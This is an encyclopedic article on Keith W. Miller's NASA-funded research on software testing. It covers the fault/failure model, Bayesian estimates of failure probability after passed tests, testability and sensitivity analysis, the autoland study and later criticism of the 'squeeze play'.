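# Keith W. Miller's research on software testing and reliability, and its place in his ethics

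## Background: Miller's research group and how faults cause failures

Keith W. Miller is a computer scientist best known for his work on computer ethics. His technical specialty was software testing. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, he and a small group of colleagues, funded largely by NASA, studied how much to trust a program that has passed every test. Passing does not prove that a program of practical size is correct, but a program that has handled a million varied inputs without a mistake deserves more trust than one that has handled ten. Miller's group tried to measure that trust and to explain why the same clean test record can justify a good deal of trust in one program and very little in another.

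### The researchers

Miller earned a master's degree in mathematics at the College of William and Mary in Virginia in 1976 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Iowa in 1983. According to his own *Keith Miller Professional Experiences*, he then taught at William and Mary until 1993, apart from two years at Virginia Commonwealth University, and throughout that decade consulted on software engineering for NASA's Langley Research Center in nearby Hampton.

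Miller's two closest collaborators on testing were Larry Morell and Jeffrey Voas. Morell directed Voas's doctoral thesis at William and Mary, and Miller sat on the committee. In *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, Voas (1990) thanks both men for supporting him with research assistantships on NASA Langley grants. Voas later took a research post at Langley. Voas and Miller mention in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* that Voas then became vice president for advanced research at Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia company. The company later took the name Cigital, and NIST's *Jeff Voas (Fed)* lists Voas as a co-founder. In 1993, Miller moved to Springfield, Illinois, to join Sangamon State University, which soon became the University of Illinois at Springfield. He continued to consult for Voas's company until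 1999.

Some programmers know Miller's name from the Park–Miller random number generator. It is named after him and Stephen Park, another member of the group, who published an article on random number generators together in 1988. Miller was also writing about ethics early on. His list of publications, *Keith Miller Peer-Reviewed Publications*, includes both an essay on ethics for computing professionals and a seven-author paper on testing for January 1992. The paper, *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* by Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), gives formulas for estimating how likely a program is to fail after it has passed all its tests.

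A different Miller, Douglas R. Miller of George Washington University, wrote on software reliability for NASA in the same years. His NASA contractor report, *Making statistical inferences about software reliability* (1988), models the times at which software fails while programmers are debugging it. The two Millers are easy to confuse because the same papers cite both, including Voas, Voas and Miller's *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*.

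### Faults, failures and random tests

The group's work depends on distinguishing faults from failures, both of which people call "bugs". A *fault* is a defect in the program's code, and a *failure* is an incorrect output that a fault causes. A program can contain a fault for years without failing. Voas and Miller don't count wrong outputs caused by the program's surroundings as failures. Voas also counts it as a failure when a program produces no output but should have.

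"Error" is used less consistently. Voas uses it to mean a programmer's mental mistake, such as misreading the specification, and Offutt and Hayes (1995), in *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*, cite an IEEE definition with the same meaning. Other writers on testing use it to mean wrong values inside a running program.

How often a fault leads to failure depends on the inputs the program receives. An *input distribution* gives the probability of each possible input, in use or in testing. For software that lands an aircraft, it would give light winds a high probability and violent gusts a low one. *Random testing* means running the program on inputs drawn at random from an input distribution, ideally the one that will hold in use. Often nobody knows that distribution. In that case, Voas treats every input as equally likely in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric*, and he concedes that this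 will bias the result by an amount he could not yet state.

Each test also needs an *oracle*, the person or mechanism that decides whether the output is correct. Voas and colleagues call this decision the most expensive and error-prone part of most testing. Automatic oracles are rare, but one exists when a new program has to reproduce exactly what an old one does, because the old program can supply the right answers.

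Miller's group wanted to estimate a program's *probability of failure*, the chance that it fails on one input drawn at random from a given input distribution. This equals the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails. It is a fixed number for a given program and distribution, but it is unknown because nobody knows which inputs cause failures. It can change when the distribution changes, even if the code stays the same.

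NASA's interest came from flight software, where only very low failure rates are tolerable. According to Voas and colleagues, a limit of one failure in ten million hours of operation means a failure probability of perhaps one in a billion per execution.

### Two reasons to test

Testers run programs to find faults, so that programmers can fix them, and to estimate reliability. Voas, Miller and Payne (1993) separate these two purposes at the outset of *An Empirical Comparison of a Dynamic Software Testability Metric*. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) base their comparison of testing methods on the same distinction in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*.

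Finding faults and estimating reliability call for different inputs. Someone looking for faults wants failures, and so does well to pick awkward cases, such as zero, the largest permitted number, or values on either side of a boundary. But the share of awkward cases that fail is a poor guide to how often the program will fail in ordinary use, just as a poll of people who have complained to a company is a poor guide to its average customer. Tests meant to estimate reliability have to resemble ordinary use, which is why Miller's group concentrated on random testing.

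Neither kind of testing can prove that a program has no faults unless it covers every possible input. Voas, Miller and Payne repeat the adage, which they credit to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that testing short of this can reveal the presence of errors but not their absence. For any program that gives the right answer on every tested input, another could be written that gives the same answers on those inputs and a wrong answer on an untested one, so passing the tests does not prove that a program is correct.

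Testers can rarely try every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. So for most programs, passed tests can support at most a statement of probability.

### From fault to failure

Why do some faults survive so much testing? The group's answer starts from what they called the fault/failure model, a description of what has to happen inside a program before a fault shows in its output. Three things must happen, in this order:

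1. The input must cause the program to execute the faulty code.
2. The execution must leave the program's data in a wrong state. Voas calls this *infection*.
3. The wrong data must affect the output. This is *propagation*.

A *data state* is the set of values that all the program's variables hold at a point between two instructions. Voas also includes the marker that determines which instruction comes next, so a faulty condition that sends the program down the wrong branch infects the data state even if every ordinary variable still has the correct value.

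Voas and Miller describe the three conditions as necessary and sufficient for a failure. They are sufficient almost by definition, since an infection that reaches the output makes it incorrect. Their necessity is more useful to know, because it means that if any condition is not met on a given run, the output is correct and the tester sees a pass.

For a single fault, the model also breaks the probability of failure into factors. It is the probability that a random input leads to execution of the faulty code, times the probability of infection given execution, times the probability of propagation given infection:

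P(failure) = P(execution) × P(infection | execution) × P(propagation | infection)

A fault can be hard to detect because one factor is small or because all three are moderate. If each factor is one in ten, the fault causes a failure once in a thousand runs on average.

Miller's group credited earlier researchers with the model. Voas says that his thesis builds on a 1981 report by Morell and Richard Hamlet on error propagation and on a longer 1984 report that Morell wrote at the University of Maryland. In the later report, Morell defined a "creation condition", which holds when replacing a piece of code with an alternative alters the computation, and a "propagation condition", which holds when the altered state leads to different output. Voas and Miller also trace the model to Richardson and Thompson, who published RELAY, a related model of error detection, in 1988.

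Morell's conditions either hold or fail in a given program state. Voas asked how likely they were to hold over a whole input distribution, which a computer can estimate by running the program many times. *Predicting where faults can hide from testing* (Voas, Morell and Miller, 1991) presented the result to a wider audience of software engineers, and the group based its later measurements of testability on that result.

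### A fault that always executes and seldom shows

Suppose a program is meant to read a positive whole number x, add 1, divide by 100, discard the remainder and print the result. The programmer has mistakenly typed x − 1 instead of x + 1.

There are no branches, so every run executes the faulty line. Every run also infects the data, because x − 1 never equals x + 1, and the stored number is always too small by 2. The first two factors are both 1. But the division throws away most of the information in the stored number, and usually the mistake goes with it. For x = 250 the correct program divides 251 by 100 and prints 2. The faulty one divides 249 by 100 and also prints 2. The outputs part company only around a multiple of 100:

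| x | Correct value before division | Faulty value before division | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 299 | 297 | 2 | 2 |
| 299 | 300 | 298 | 3 | 2 |
| 300 | 301 | 299 | 3 | 2 |
| 301 | 302 | 300 | 3 | 3 |

In any 100 consecutive values of x, only the two that end in 99 and 00 give a wrong output. If all 100 values are equally likely, the probability of propagation is 0.02, so the probability of failure is 1 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.02.

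A single test with x = 250 executes every line of this program and passes. A common rule of thumb is to execute each statement at least once, but testers could satisfy it here and learn almost nothing. Random testing does better, but 50 random tests would still all pass about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the program divided by 10,000 instead, the probability of failure would be 0.0002, and even a thousand random tests would miss the fault about 80 percent of the time. A tester deliberately looking for faults, however, might well try 99 and 100 first.

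The figure of 0.02 depends on both the program and the input distribution. If users only enter numbers between 110 and 190, the probability of failure is zero and the fault is harmless to them. If they only enter round hundreds, the program fails every time.

The later code matters as much as the fault. Voas and Miller single out the operation *a* mod *b*, which gives the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*, as a place where faults easily escape random tests if *a* is much larger than *b*. Like integer division, it maps many different values to one result, but it conceals different mistakes. If "mod 100" replaced the division in the example, the fault would show on every run, because two numbers that differ by 2 never leave the same remainder when divided by 100. Mod 100 would conceal an error only if the value were wrong by a multiple of 100.

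Faults can also go unnoticed at the two earlier steps. The simplest case is a fault in code that rarely runs. For infection, Voas gives the example of a line that should replace x with x mod 10,000,000, in a program where x is almost always positive and below 100. Many wrong constants would also leave such values of x unchanged, so the faulty line could run constantly without corrupting anything. For propagation, he imagines a program that prints x times y, where y is almost always zero, so a wrong x would rarely affect the output.

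All this applies to one fault at a time. Programs often have several, and Voas warns that removing one can then raise the failure rate. In the example, suppose a second mistaken line adds 2 to the stored number just before the division. The two faults cancel, and every output is correct. If a programmer repairs only one of them, whichever it is, the probability of failure rises from 0 to 0.02. Voas also points out that the same fault can have very different effects in different places. If the example's specification had asked for the division first and the addition afterwards, typing − 1 for + 1 would have made every output wrong.

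The model is still taught. Praphamontripong (2026), in course slides from the University of Virginia, calls the first condition reachability and presents the model with a fourth, revealability. This condition requires the oracle, whether a person or a mechanism, to examine the incorrect part of the output and recognise the error. The calculations of Miller's group count every failure that occurs in a test as detected, which assumes an oracle that never misses one.

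## Estimating the probability of failure when no test has failed

If a program passes every random test, the share of tests that failed is zero however many tests there were, so that share is a poor estimate of the probability of failure. The formulas that Miller and colleagues published in 1992 take the number of tests into account. They also allow for possible differences between the tests and the way people will use the program, and for anything testers know about the program besides its test results.

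### From passed tests to an estimate

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about the probability of failure before testing. Each test result updates that distribution. The prior is defined by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like the results of imaginary earlier tests with *a* failures and *b* successes.

JUMBL, a software tool for statistical testing, uses the method under the name "Miller reliability". If the real tests produce *f* failures and *s* successes, its documentation gives the expected reliability, or chance that a run succeeds, as:

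(s + b) / (s + f + a + b)

The real results simply join the imaginary ones. Despite the title of the 1992 paper, the formula also works when some tests fail.

For someone who knows nothing about the program, JUMBL sets *a* and *b* to 1. This prior makes every probability of failure between 0 and 1 equally likely. After T tests, all passed, the expected probability of failure is then:

1 / (T + 2)

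A program with probability of failure θ passes T independent tests with probability (1 − θ)ᵀ. Since all values of θ were equally likely before testing, each value is weighted by (1 − θ)ᵀ afterward. The estimate is the weighted average of θ, which is the integral of θ(1 − θ)ᵀ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of (1 − θ)ᵀ over the same range. The first integral is 1/((T + 1)(T + 2)) and the second is 1/(T + 1), so the estimate is 1/(T + 2).

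So the estimate is about 0.08 after ten passed tests, 0.001 after a thousand and one in a million after a million. It is also very uncertain. After a thousand passes, the standard deviation is about 0.001, as large as the estimate. JUMBL's documentation suggests using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to calculate an interval from the standard deviation. But it wrongly gives about one standard deviation for 95 percent coverage, when the inequality requires about 4.5.

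### What the prior contributes

Before any tests, the uniform prior implies that the program will fail on half its runs. Few testers believe that about a program they are about to release. The prior is where they can put what they do know, and it changes the answer:

| Prior failures, *a* | Prior successes, *b* | Expected probability of failure before testing | After 1,000 passes | After 1,000,000 passes |
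|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00000099 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

*a* and *b* can be fractions between 0 and 1, even though no one can run a fraction of a test. Such values represent the belief that the program is probably either very good or very bad.

The common defense of Bayesian methods, that enough data will swamp the prior, holds here for *b* but not for *a*. The 9,999 imaginary successes in the second row make a large difference after a thousand tests and almost none after a million. But when no test fails, the estimate is close to *a* divided by T, so someone who starts with *a* = 10 will always end up with about ten times the estimate of someone who starts with *a* = 1. Both estimates shrink with more testing, but the ratio between them stays about the same.

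Miller and colleagues recommend the method particularly for life-critical software and for reusable software. If a reused component has already run 50,000 times without failing, a tester could add 50,000 to *b*. After a thousand new passes, the estimate would be about 0.00002 instead of 0.001. But the full 50,000 should count only if the old runs resemble the new ones.

### When the tests differ from use

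The 1992 formulas do not require all inputs to be equally likely, and testers can adjust the estimate if they change their minds about the input distribution. They could, for example, divide the inputs into classes and estimate the probability of failure for each class separately.

Suppose a landing program passes 900 tests in light winds and 100 in gusts. With a uniform prior for each class, the expected probability of failure is 1/902 in light winds and 1/102 in gusts. If a tenth of real landings are gusty, the overall estimate is 0.9/902 + 0.1/102, or about 0.002. If the aircraft moves to a mountain airport where half the landings are gusty, the estimate can be recalculated without new tests, and it rises to about 0.0055.

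But dividing the inputs doubled the estimate from 0.001 for the same thousand passes, because each class now has its own imaginary failure. A tester who used ten classes without adjusting the priors would get an even higher estimate. Reweighting also cannot make up for missing tests, because a class with no tests keeps its prior estimate, which is one half under the uniform prior.

JUMBL uses a finer division, representing the use of a program as a network of states connected by arcs, each with a probability. It calculates a Miller reliability for each arc from that arc's prior and test results. It also estimates the reliability of a complete use, which is typically lower than that of a single step because a use usually takes several steps.

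### Hamlet's bound

The same test record can support another kind of statement, which needs no prior. Voas and colleagues take it from Richard Hamlet, who called it "probable correctness". If a program has passed T tests, the confidence C that its probability of failure is at most θ is:

C = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵀ

A program that fails on 0.3 percent of inputs would pass a thousand random tests only about 5 percent of the time. So after a thousand passes, testers can be 95 percent confident that the probability of failure is no more than about 0.003.

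This is three times the expected value of 0.001, but the two figures do not conflict. The expected value is an average over all the values the probability of failure might have, and the bound is a level that it probably does not exceed. The bound alone does not determine the expected value. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a program fails once in 10,000 runs and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it fails on half its runs. That person is 99 percent sure that the probability of failure is below 0.001, yet its expected value is about 0.005.

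Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, had earlier objected to statements that combine a confidence with a probability. Such statements leave it unclear whether testers should want high confidence in a modest reliability or modest confidence in a high one, and Hamlet thought a single number would be better. He also thought the required number of tests was much too low. If a program passes 45 tests, that gives 90 percent confidence in a reliability of 95 percent, however large the program is. The estimate from Miller's group is a single number, but it doesn't depend on the program's size either, unless someone includes that in the prior.

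The difference between a bound and a prediction mattered in the assessment of a program designed to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The utility company offered to show statistically that the program would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. For 99 percent confidence, the classical calculation requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and the Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior requires 4,602.

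Although the numbers are almost the same, Littlewood and Wright prefer the Bayesian version because it also yields predictions. With a uniform prior, a program that has passed *T* tests without failing has a (*T* + 1)/(*T* + *n* + 1) chance of passing the next *n* tests as well. After 4,602 passes, the shutdown program would have an 18 percent chance of failing at least once in its next thousand demands. As a rule of thumb, a program that has never failed has about an even chance of passing as many more tests as it has already passed.

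### The limit of testing

The formula 1/(T + 2) implies that testers need about a billion passed tests to bring the expected probability of failure down to one in a billion. At one test per second, this would take almost 32 years. Reaching a 95 percent upper bound of one in a billion would take about 95 years.

A thousand computers could finish the billion tests in 12 days if each test took about a second and an automatic oracle could check the results. But one failure in a billion executions may still be far too many. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs per second reaches a billion executions in a little over three years of operation.

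Butler and Finelli worked at NASA Langley, which funded Miller's group. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, starts from the requirement for the whole flight. If a system may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten.

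They also consider whether testers could save time by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment on six programs, the failure rate had fallen roughly exponentially as faults were removed. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years on average, even if the trend held that far.

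Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception to the argument for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. With one input a day, testing would take 1.3 years. The exception doesn't cover flight control, because its inputs arrive ten or more times a second and nobody can slow them down.

An optimistic prior does not remove the limit. Testers could start with *a* = 1 and *b* = one billion and get the estimate they want after a million passes, but the estimate would have been practically the same before any tests. The evidence for it would have to come from something other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that combining test results with other kinds of evidence helps too little to solve the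 problem.

They do not think the requirement itself is unreasonable. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### What an insurer would charge

Voas and colleagues propose that an insurer price this uncertainty by multiplying the largest possible loss by Hamlet's bound and adding a profit. For a loss of $1 million, a million passed tests and 95 percent confidence, the premium before profit is about $3 per execution. Software that runs a thousand times a day would cost about $3,000 a day to insure. After ten passed tests, a single execution would cost more than $250,000 to insure.

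Every successful run counts as another test in their model, so the premium slowly falls. Even so, the first year's premiums would total about $930,000, nearly the whole sum insured.

This is partly because the model bases the premium on the upper bound on the probability of failure. An insurer who instead charged for the expected loss, using the estimate from Miller's group with a uniform prior, would ask about $1 per execution. The other $2 is a safety margin that depends on the chosen confidence level. At 99.9 percent confidence, the premium rises to $7, even though the program and its test record are the same. An insurer may well want a margin when the risk is this uncertain, but a conventional confidence level is an odd way to set it. Voas and colleagues expected to reduce the premiums substantially by adding information about how easily faults in the program could escape testing.

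### Test inputs, oracles and repairs

All these figures assume that tests resemble use, and Hamlet doubted that they often do. Randomly generated data look nothing like a radar signal or a payroll file. Recordings of real signals and old payroll files can help, but Hamlet also thought that some large programs consist mostly of special cases, so that good behaviour on common inputs is little evidence of good behaviour on rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini are less pessimistic and cite industrial cases in which programs later performed in operation as testing had predicted. They add that nobody could yet test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, which is a reason not to rely too much on reweighting.

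The oracle is another weak point. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, observe that thousands or millions of tests require an automatic oracle, and that most automatic oracles check only some of the conditions that a correct output must meet. If an oracle misses half of all failures, whatever the input, a thousand tests that it passes provide only about as much evidence as five hundred passed by a perfect oracle, and the expected probability of failure is about 0.002 instead of 0.001.

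Repairs raise a different problem, because the program that passes the later tests is no longer the one that failed the earlier ones. Okamura, Furumura and Dohi (2004) show that continuing to count the old failures can make the reliability estimate too low. They simulated a program with 100 possible test cases, 50 of which initially failed, and assumed that every failure led to a successful repair. In one simulation, testers ran each case once. By the end the program was perfect, but the formula from Miller's group still gave a reliability of 0.5. Okamura, Furumura and Dohi propose a modified formula that applies the estimated failure rate only to the cases not yet tested.

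Their correction depends on every repair working and causing no new faults. That assumption is dangerous for safety-critical software, since a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. Bertolino and Strigini describe the normal practice as restarting the test count from zero after every repair, so that it includes only tests of the final version.

Littlewood and Wright show that starting the test again after a failure can be too lenient, because it ignores the evidence an early failure gives that the program is poor. In the reactor case, if the first failure came on demand 1,000, their calculation would require another 5,635 passes to reach the 99 percent bound, rather than the 4,602 that a fresh start would require. If it came on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more would be necessary. They find this second result too generous and prefer to set the target as a prediction about future demands,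 because a failure then always makes the next test longer. They admit that this version still leaves out the chance that a repair does harm.

### Perfect programs and cautious priors

A program might also contain no faults. The priors in the 1992 method are spread over a continuous range of values, so they give no weight to a probability of failure of exactly zero, and no number of passed tests can change that. Bertolino and Strigini instead assign a separate probability to the program having no faults.

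This can change the answer greatly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a program is perfect and otherwise uses the uniform prior. After a thousand passes, the chance of perfection rises to 99 percent, and the expected probability of failure falls from 0.001 to about 0.000009. But the uniform prior implies that most faulty programs fail often and so would probably have failed during the tests. If faulty programs typically failed once in a million runs, the same thousand passes would leave the chance of perfection at about 10 percent. Voas and Miller's later "squeeze play" is an attempt to estimate how often a faulty program would fail.

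Few assessors could justify a complete prior in such detail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) lists the 1992 paper among earlier Bayesian work and uses an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 runs, and wants to know how sure they can be after testing that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10 percent just above one in 1,000, where a program that misses the target is hardest to detect. If the program passes 1,000 tests, the assessor can be at least 95.7 percent sure that it meets the target. This figure still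 depends on the initial 90 percent, but the assessor has to defend only that one belief, not a whole distribution.

Salako and Zhao also drop the assumption that test results are independent. A self-driving car that enters unfamiliar conditions may make several mistakes in a row, and successes can cluster too. Once assessors allow for such clustering, an unbroken series of passes is weaker evidence than it looks. In some of the cases they analyse, it even justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures would. If assessors start with too little confidence in the program, further passes eventually make them less confident that it is reliable enough.

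## Testability: the chance that a test reveals a fault

The estimates from random testing depend only on how many tests a program passed and on the tester's prior, not on what happens inside the program. But a thousand passes are better evidence that a program is correct if almost any mistake in it would spoil the output than if it throws away most of what it calculates. Voas and Miller used "testability" to mean the chance that a test reveals a fault, and they tried to measure it.

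### What testability means

Voas and Miller define testability as the predicted probability that a test will reveal a fault if the program contains one. It depends on both the program and how testers choose the inputs, so the same code can have high testability under one input distribution and low testability under another.

Other writers used "testability" to mean how easy it is to find inputs that execute every statement or branch. The faulty division program described earlier is highly testable by that standard, but much less so by Voas and Miller's, because most inputs do not reveal its fault.

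Testability is also separate from correctness. In *An Empirical Comparison of a Dynamic Software Testability Metric* (1993), Voas, Miller and Payne compare a program to an urn that holds one ball for each possible input. Black balls are inputs that cause failures, and a string ties together all those that belong to one fault. Testability is a prediction of how long the strings are, if there are any. A correct program has no black balls, but it still has a testability, which is the failure rate it would have if it were faulty. Bertolino and Strigini observe that nobody can measure this rate with certainty until the faults have been found, and by then it is no longer of interest.

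### Sensitivity analysis

Voas and Miller's method of estimating testability, sensitivity analysis, follows the three steps from fault to failure. It is also called PIE, for propagation, infection and execution. The analysis works through a program one *location* at a time, where a location is a single instruction, such as an assignment or the condition in an "if" statement. It produces three kinds of estimate:

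- **Execution:** the share of random inputs that cause the location to run.
- **Infection:** the share of runs of the location in which a small deliberate change to its code, called a mutant, produces a different data state. If the original and the mutant differ in 345 runs out of 1,000, the estimate is 0.345.
- **Propagation:** the share of trials in which the output changes after the tool stops the program just past the location, replaces the value of one variable with a random one and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 trials out of 10, the estimate is 0.3.

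A location has an infection estimate for each mutant and a propagation estimate for each variable. Its score is the execution estimate times the lowest infection estimate times the lowest propagation estimate. The program's testability is the lowest location score above zero.

The analysis needs no oracle because it only compares the program with altered copies of itself, so a computer can do nearly all the work. PISCES, a commercial tool that Jeffery Payne wrote at Voas's company, did this for C programs.

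The results depend on whether the artificial changes resemble real mistakes. Voas concedes that checking this for each mutant would take too much work, so he generates mutants by fixed rules, such as substituting the wrong variable or operator, or replacing "or" with "and".

The random values used for propagation can also mislead. The correct version of the division program adds 1 to x and divides by 100. One of Voas's rules replaces a value with a random one between half and one and a half times its size. If x is 5,000, the stored number is 5,001, and the replacement is between about 2,500 and 7,500. The output then changes about 98 percent of the time. But if the programmer had typed − 1 for + 1, the output would have been wrong for only 2 percent of inputs, because that mistake changes the stored number by 2, while the random replacement usually changes it by hundreds or thousands.

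Multiplying the lowest estimates, by contrast, tends to make scores too low. The mutant that infects least often may not produce the kind of wrong value that propagates least often, so a location's score can be lower than would be right for any likely fault there. It is therefore hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

### Designing programs that conceal less

Sensitivity analysis needs finished code, so for earlier stages Voas and Miller propose the domain/range ratio, which is the number of possible inputs to a function divided by the number of possible outputs. If many inputs share each output, wrong values inside the function are more likely to produce the right answer.

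The ratio is only a rough guide. If x runs from 1 to 10,000, dividing by 100 and taking the remainder after division by 100 have about the same ratio, but only the division hides the slip in the earlier example. In *Investigating the Partial Relationship Between Testability and the Dynamic Range-to-Domain Ratio*, Al-Khanjari and Woodward (2003) calculated the inverse of the ratio while programs ran and compared it with testability. The relationship was strong for some programs and functions and weak for others.

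Voas and Miller advise designers to keep operations with a high ratio within a few simple modules, where programmers can use proofs, closer inspection or exhaustive testing instead of relying on random tests. They also recommend that a module return more of its internal state. If the division program also printed the number it was about to divide, the fault would show on every run.

This conflicts with information hiding, the widely accepted principle that a module should hide its inner workings from the rest of the program. Voas and Miller agree that hiding makes programs easier to move between systems and reduces mistakes where modules meet. But they argue that testability is a competing interest, and that designers should reveal as much as is practical.

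### The autoland study

NASA gave the group a version of the Boeing 737's autopilot and automatic landing system that a programming tool under development at Langley had generated. The program was based on the specification of the real system, but no commercial aircraft used the code, and Boeing had no part in the experiment. As far as NASA knew, the program had never failed.

The program had about 3,000 lines and 58 functions, and was the largest yet to go through the whole analysis. Voas and colleagues ran it on 2,000 random inputs representing landings in still air, moderate wind and extremely strong, gusty wind. The analysis took 55 hours on a workstation.

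They compared the results with cyclomatic complexity, a common measure based on the number of separate paths through the code. All 58 functions counted as simple, since none scored above 7, or above 10 on an extended version of the measure. But only 15 had a testability above 0.01. Voas and colleagues considered the other 43 more likely to hide faults, although several were small enough to test exhaustively. In *A Comparison Of A Dynamic Software Testability Metric To Static Cyclomatic Complexity* (1994), Voas, Miller and Payne extended the comparison to the aircraft's yaw damper, which reduces side-to-side swinging.

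The two measures clearly disagree, as expected, since cyclomatic complexity ignores the data and the input distribution. But the autoland study could not show which better predicts where faults escape testing, because the program had no known faults to compare them against.

For the program as a whole, PISCES reported a testability below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in four million, and recommended 11,982,927 tests. Hamlet's formula reproduces this number. If a fault would make the program fail with probability *h*, the number of passes needed for 95 percent confidence is:

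T = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

With *h* = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, T is 11,982,927.6. Running that many tests at one per second would take about 139 days, and Voas and colleagues call it impractical.

A sample of 2,000 inputs is far too small to support the precision of the eight digits. If a location never runs on 2,000 random inputs, one can be 95 percent confident only that it runs on less than about 0.15 percent of all inputs. Such a sample cannot directly measure a rate of one in four million, so the figure has to come from multiplying estimates and from the way PISCES handles zeros.

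The word "below" means that at least one location never ran or never affected the output. This would give a testability of zero and require infinitely many tests, so PISCES replaces the zero with a small number. The reported value equals (1/2,000)², as it would if two of a location's three estimates were 1/2,000 and the third were 1, though this may be a coincidence.

Voas and colleagues call the estimate conservative because a low testability leads to more tests. But the calculation requires a lower bound on the true testability, and the value PISCES reported is probably higher than the true testability. If the true testability were a tenth of that value, the program would need about 120 million tests.

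### The squeeze play

The recommended number of tests comes from an argument that Voas and Miller called the squeeze play. Random testing makes faults that cause frequent failures unlikely, and high testability makes faults that cause rare failures unlikely. If both hold, there is little room left for any fault at all. In the version they published in 1992, the argument has five steps:

1. The program has passed T random tests from the input distribution that will hold in use, and the oracle made no mistakes.
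2. If the program is faulty, it contains exactly one fault, which is equally likely to be at any location.
3. The scores of the locations therefore indicate how often a fault would make the program fail. Voas and Miller turn them into a probability distribution and choose a low value *h* that, for example, 90 percent of the distribution exceeds.
4. With 90 percent confidence, then, the program either never fails or fails with a probability above *h*.
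5. A program that failed with a probability above *h* would pass all T tests with a probability of less than (1 − h)ᵀ. The tests therefore give confidence of at least 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ that the program never fails.

This conclusion is much stronger than testing alone can support. If the autoland program passed 12 million tests, Hamlet's formula would give 95 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in four million runs. With the squeeze play, the same tests would give 95 percent confidence that it never fails, but only by assuming that no fault could cause failures less often than once in four million runs.

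Showing that a program probably has no faults would be very useful for software that runs constantly. Bertolino and Strigini consider a program that runs 20 times a second for ten years, which is more than six billion runs. To have a 99 percent chance of never failing in that time, it would need a probability of failure below two in a trillion per run. A 99 percent probability that it contains no faults would give the same assurance, however long it runs.

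Voas and Miller called the method experimental and said they did not yet know whether industrial programs could be testable enough for it to work. To be testable enough, programs would need fairly simple functions and straightforward code. They did not expect realistic software to be free of faults, though their analysis could not rule it out. In the autoland study, they and Payne added that they could not guarantee an assessment as precise as life-critical flight software requires, because testing can never give strong evidence about code with low testability. They still thought it premature to call such an assessment impossible for every system.

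### Confidence and probability

Bertolino and Strigini agreed that testability could help to interpret passed tests, but in 1996 they published a detailed criticism of the way Voas and Miller used it. One of their objections concerns the final step of the squeeze play. Suppose a program would fail each test with probability 0.001 if it were faulty, and it passes 5,000 tests. The confidence that it is fault-free is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent. It is tempting to read this as a 99.3 percent chance that the program is fault-free, but that chance also depends on how likely the program was to be fault-free before testing:

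| Prior probability that the program is fault-free | Confidence after 5,000 passes | Probability that it is fault-free after 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 99.3% | 94% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 13% |

If 1 percent of 10,000 programs are fault-free, all 100 of those pass, and about 67 of the 9,900 faulty ones also pass by luck. Only about 60 percent of the 167 or so programs that pass are therefore fault-free. The 99.3 percent measures how well the tests catch faulty programs, which doesn't depend on how common good programs are.

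Bertolino and Strigini also imagine two programs, one written by notorious incompetents and the other by the best company in the field. If both passed the same small number of tests, the confidence in each would be equal, though clearly no one should trust them equally. Voas and Miller had noted that Hamlet's "probable correctness" would be called a confidence in conventional statistics, but they still stated their own conclusion as a probability that the program never fails.

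Despite this objection, the squeeze play is still usable if the assessor states a prior probability, before testing, that the software has no faults. If that prior is 50 percent, the probability and the confidence are almost equal. For most software, though, even a prior of 10 percent would be optimistic.

### When high testability does harm

The more serious objection is to high testability as a goal. In *Software testability*, Voas and Miller (1995) focus on the probability that code will fail if it is faulty, rather than on finding incorrect code. Bertolino and Strigini quote their advice to design software with "a greater ability to fail" when it contains faults, and call that advice dangerous.

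A fault that often causes failures is easier to catch in testing, but if testers miss it, it will also often cause failures in use. This is because, when the tests resemble use, Voas and Miller's testability is the failure rate of a faulty program. Large programs commonly contain many faults but remain reliable because those faults rarely affect the output.

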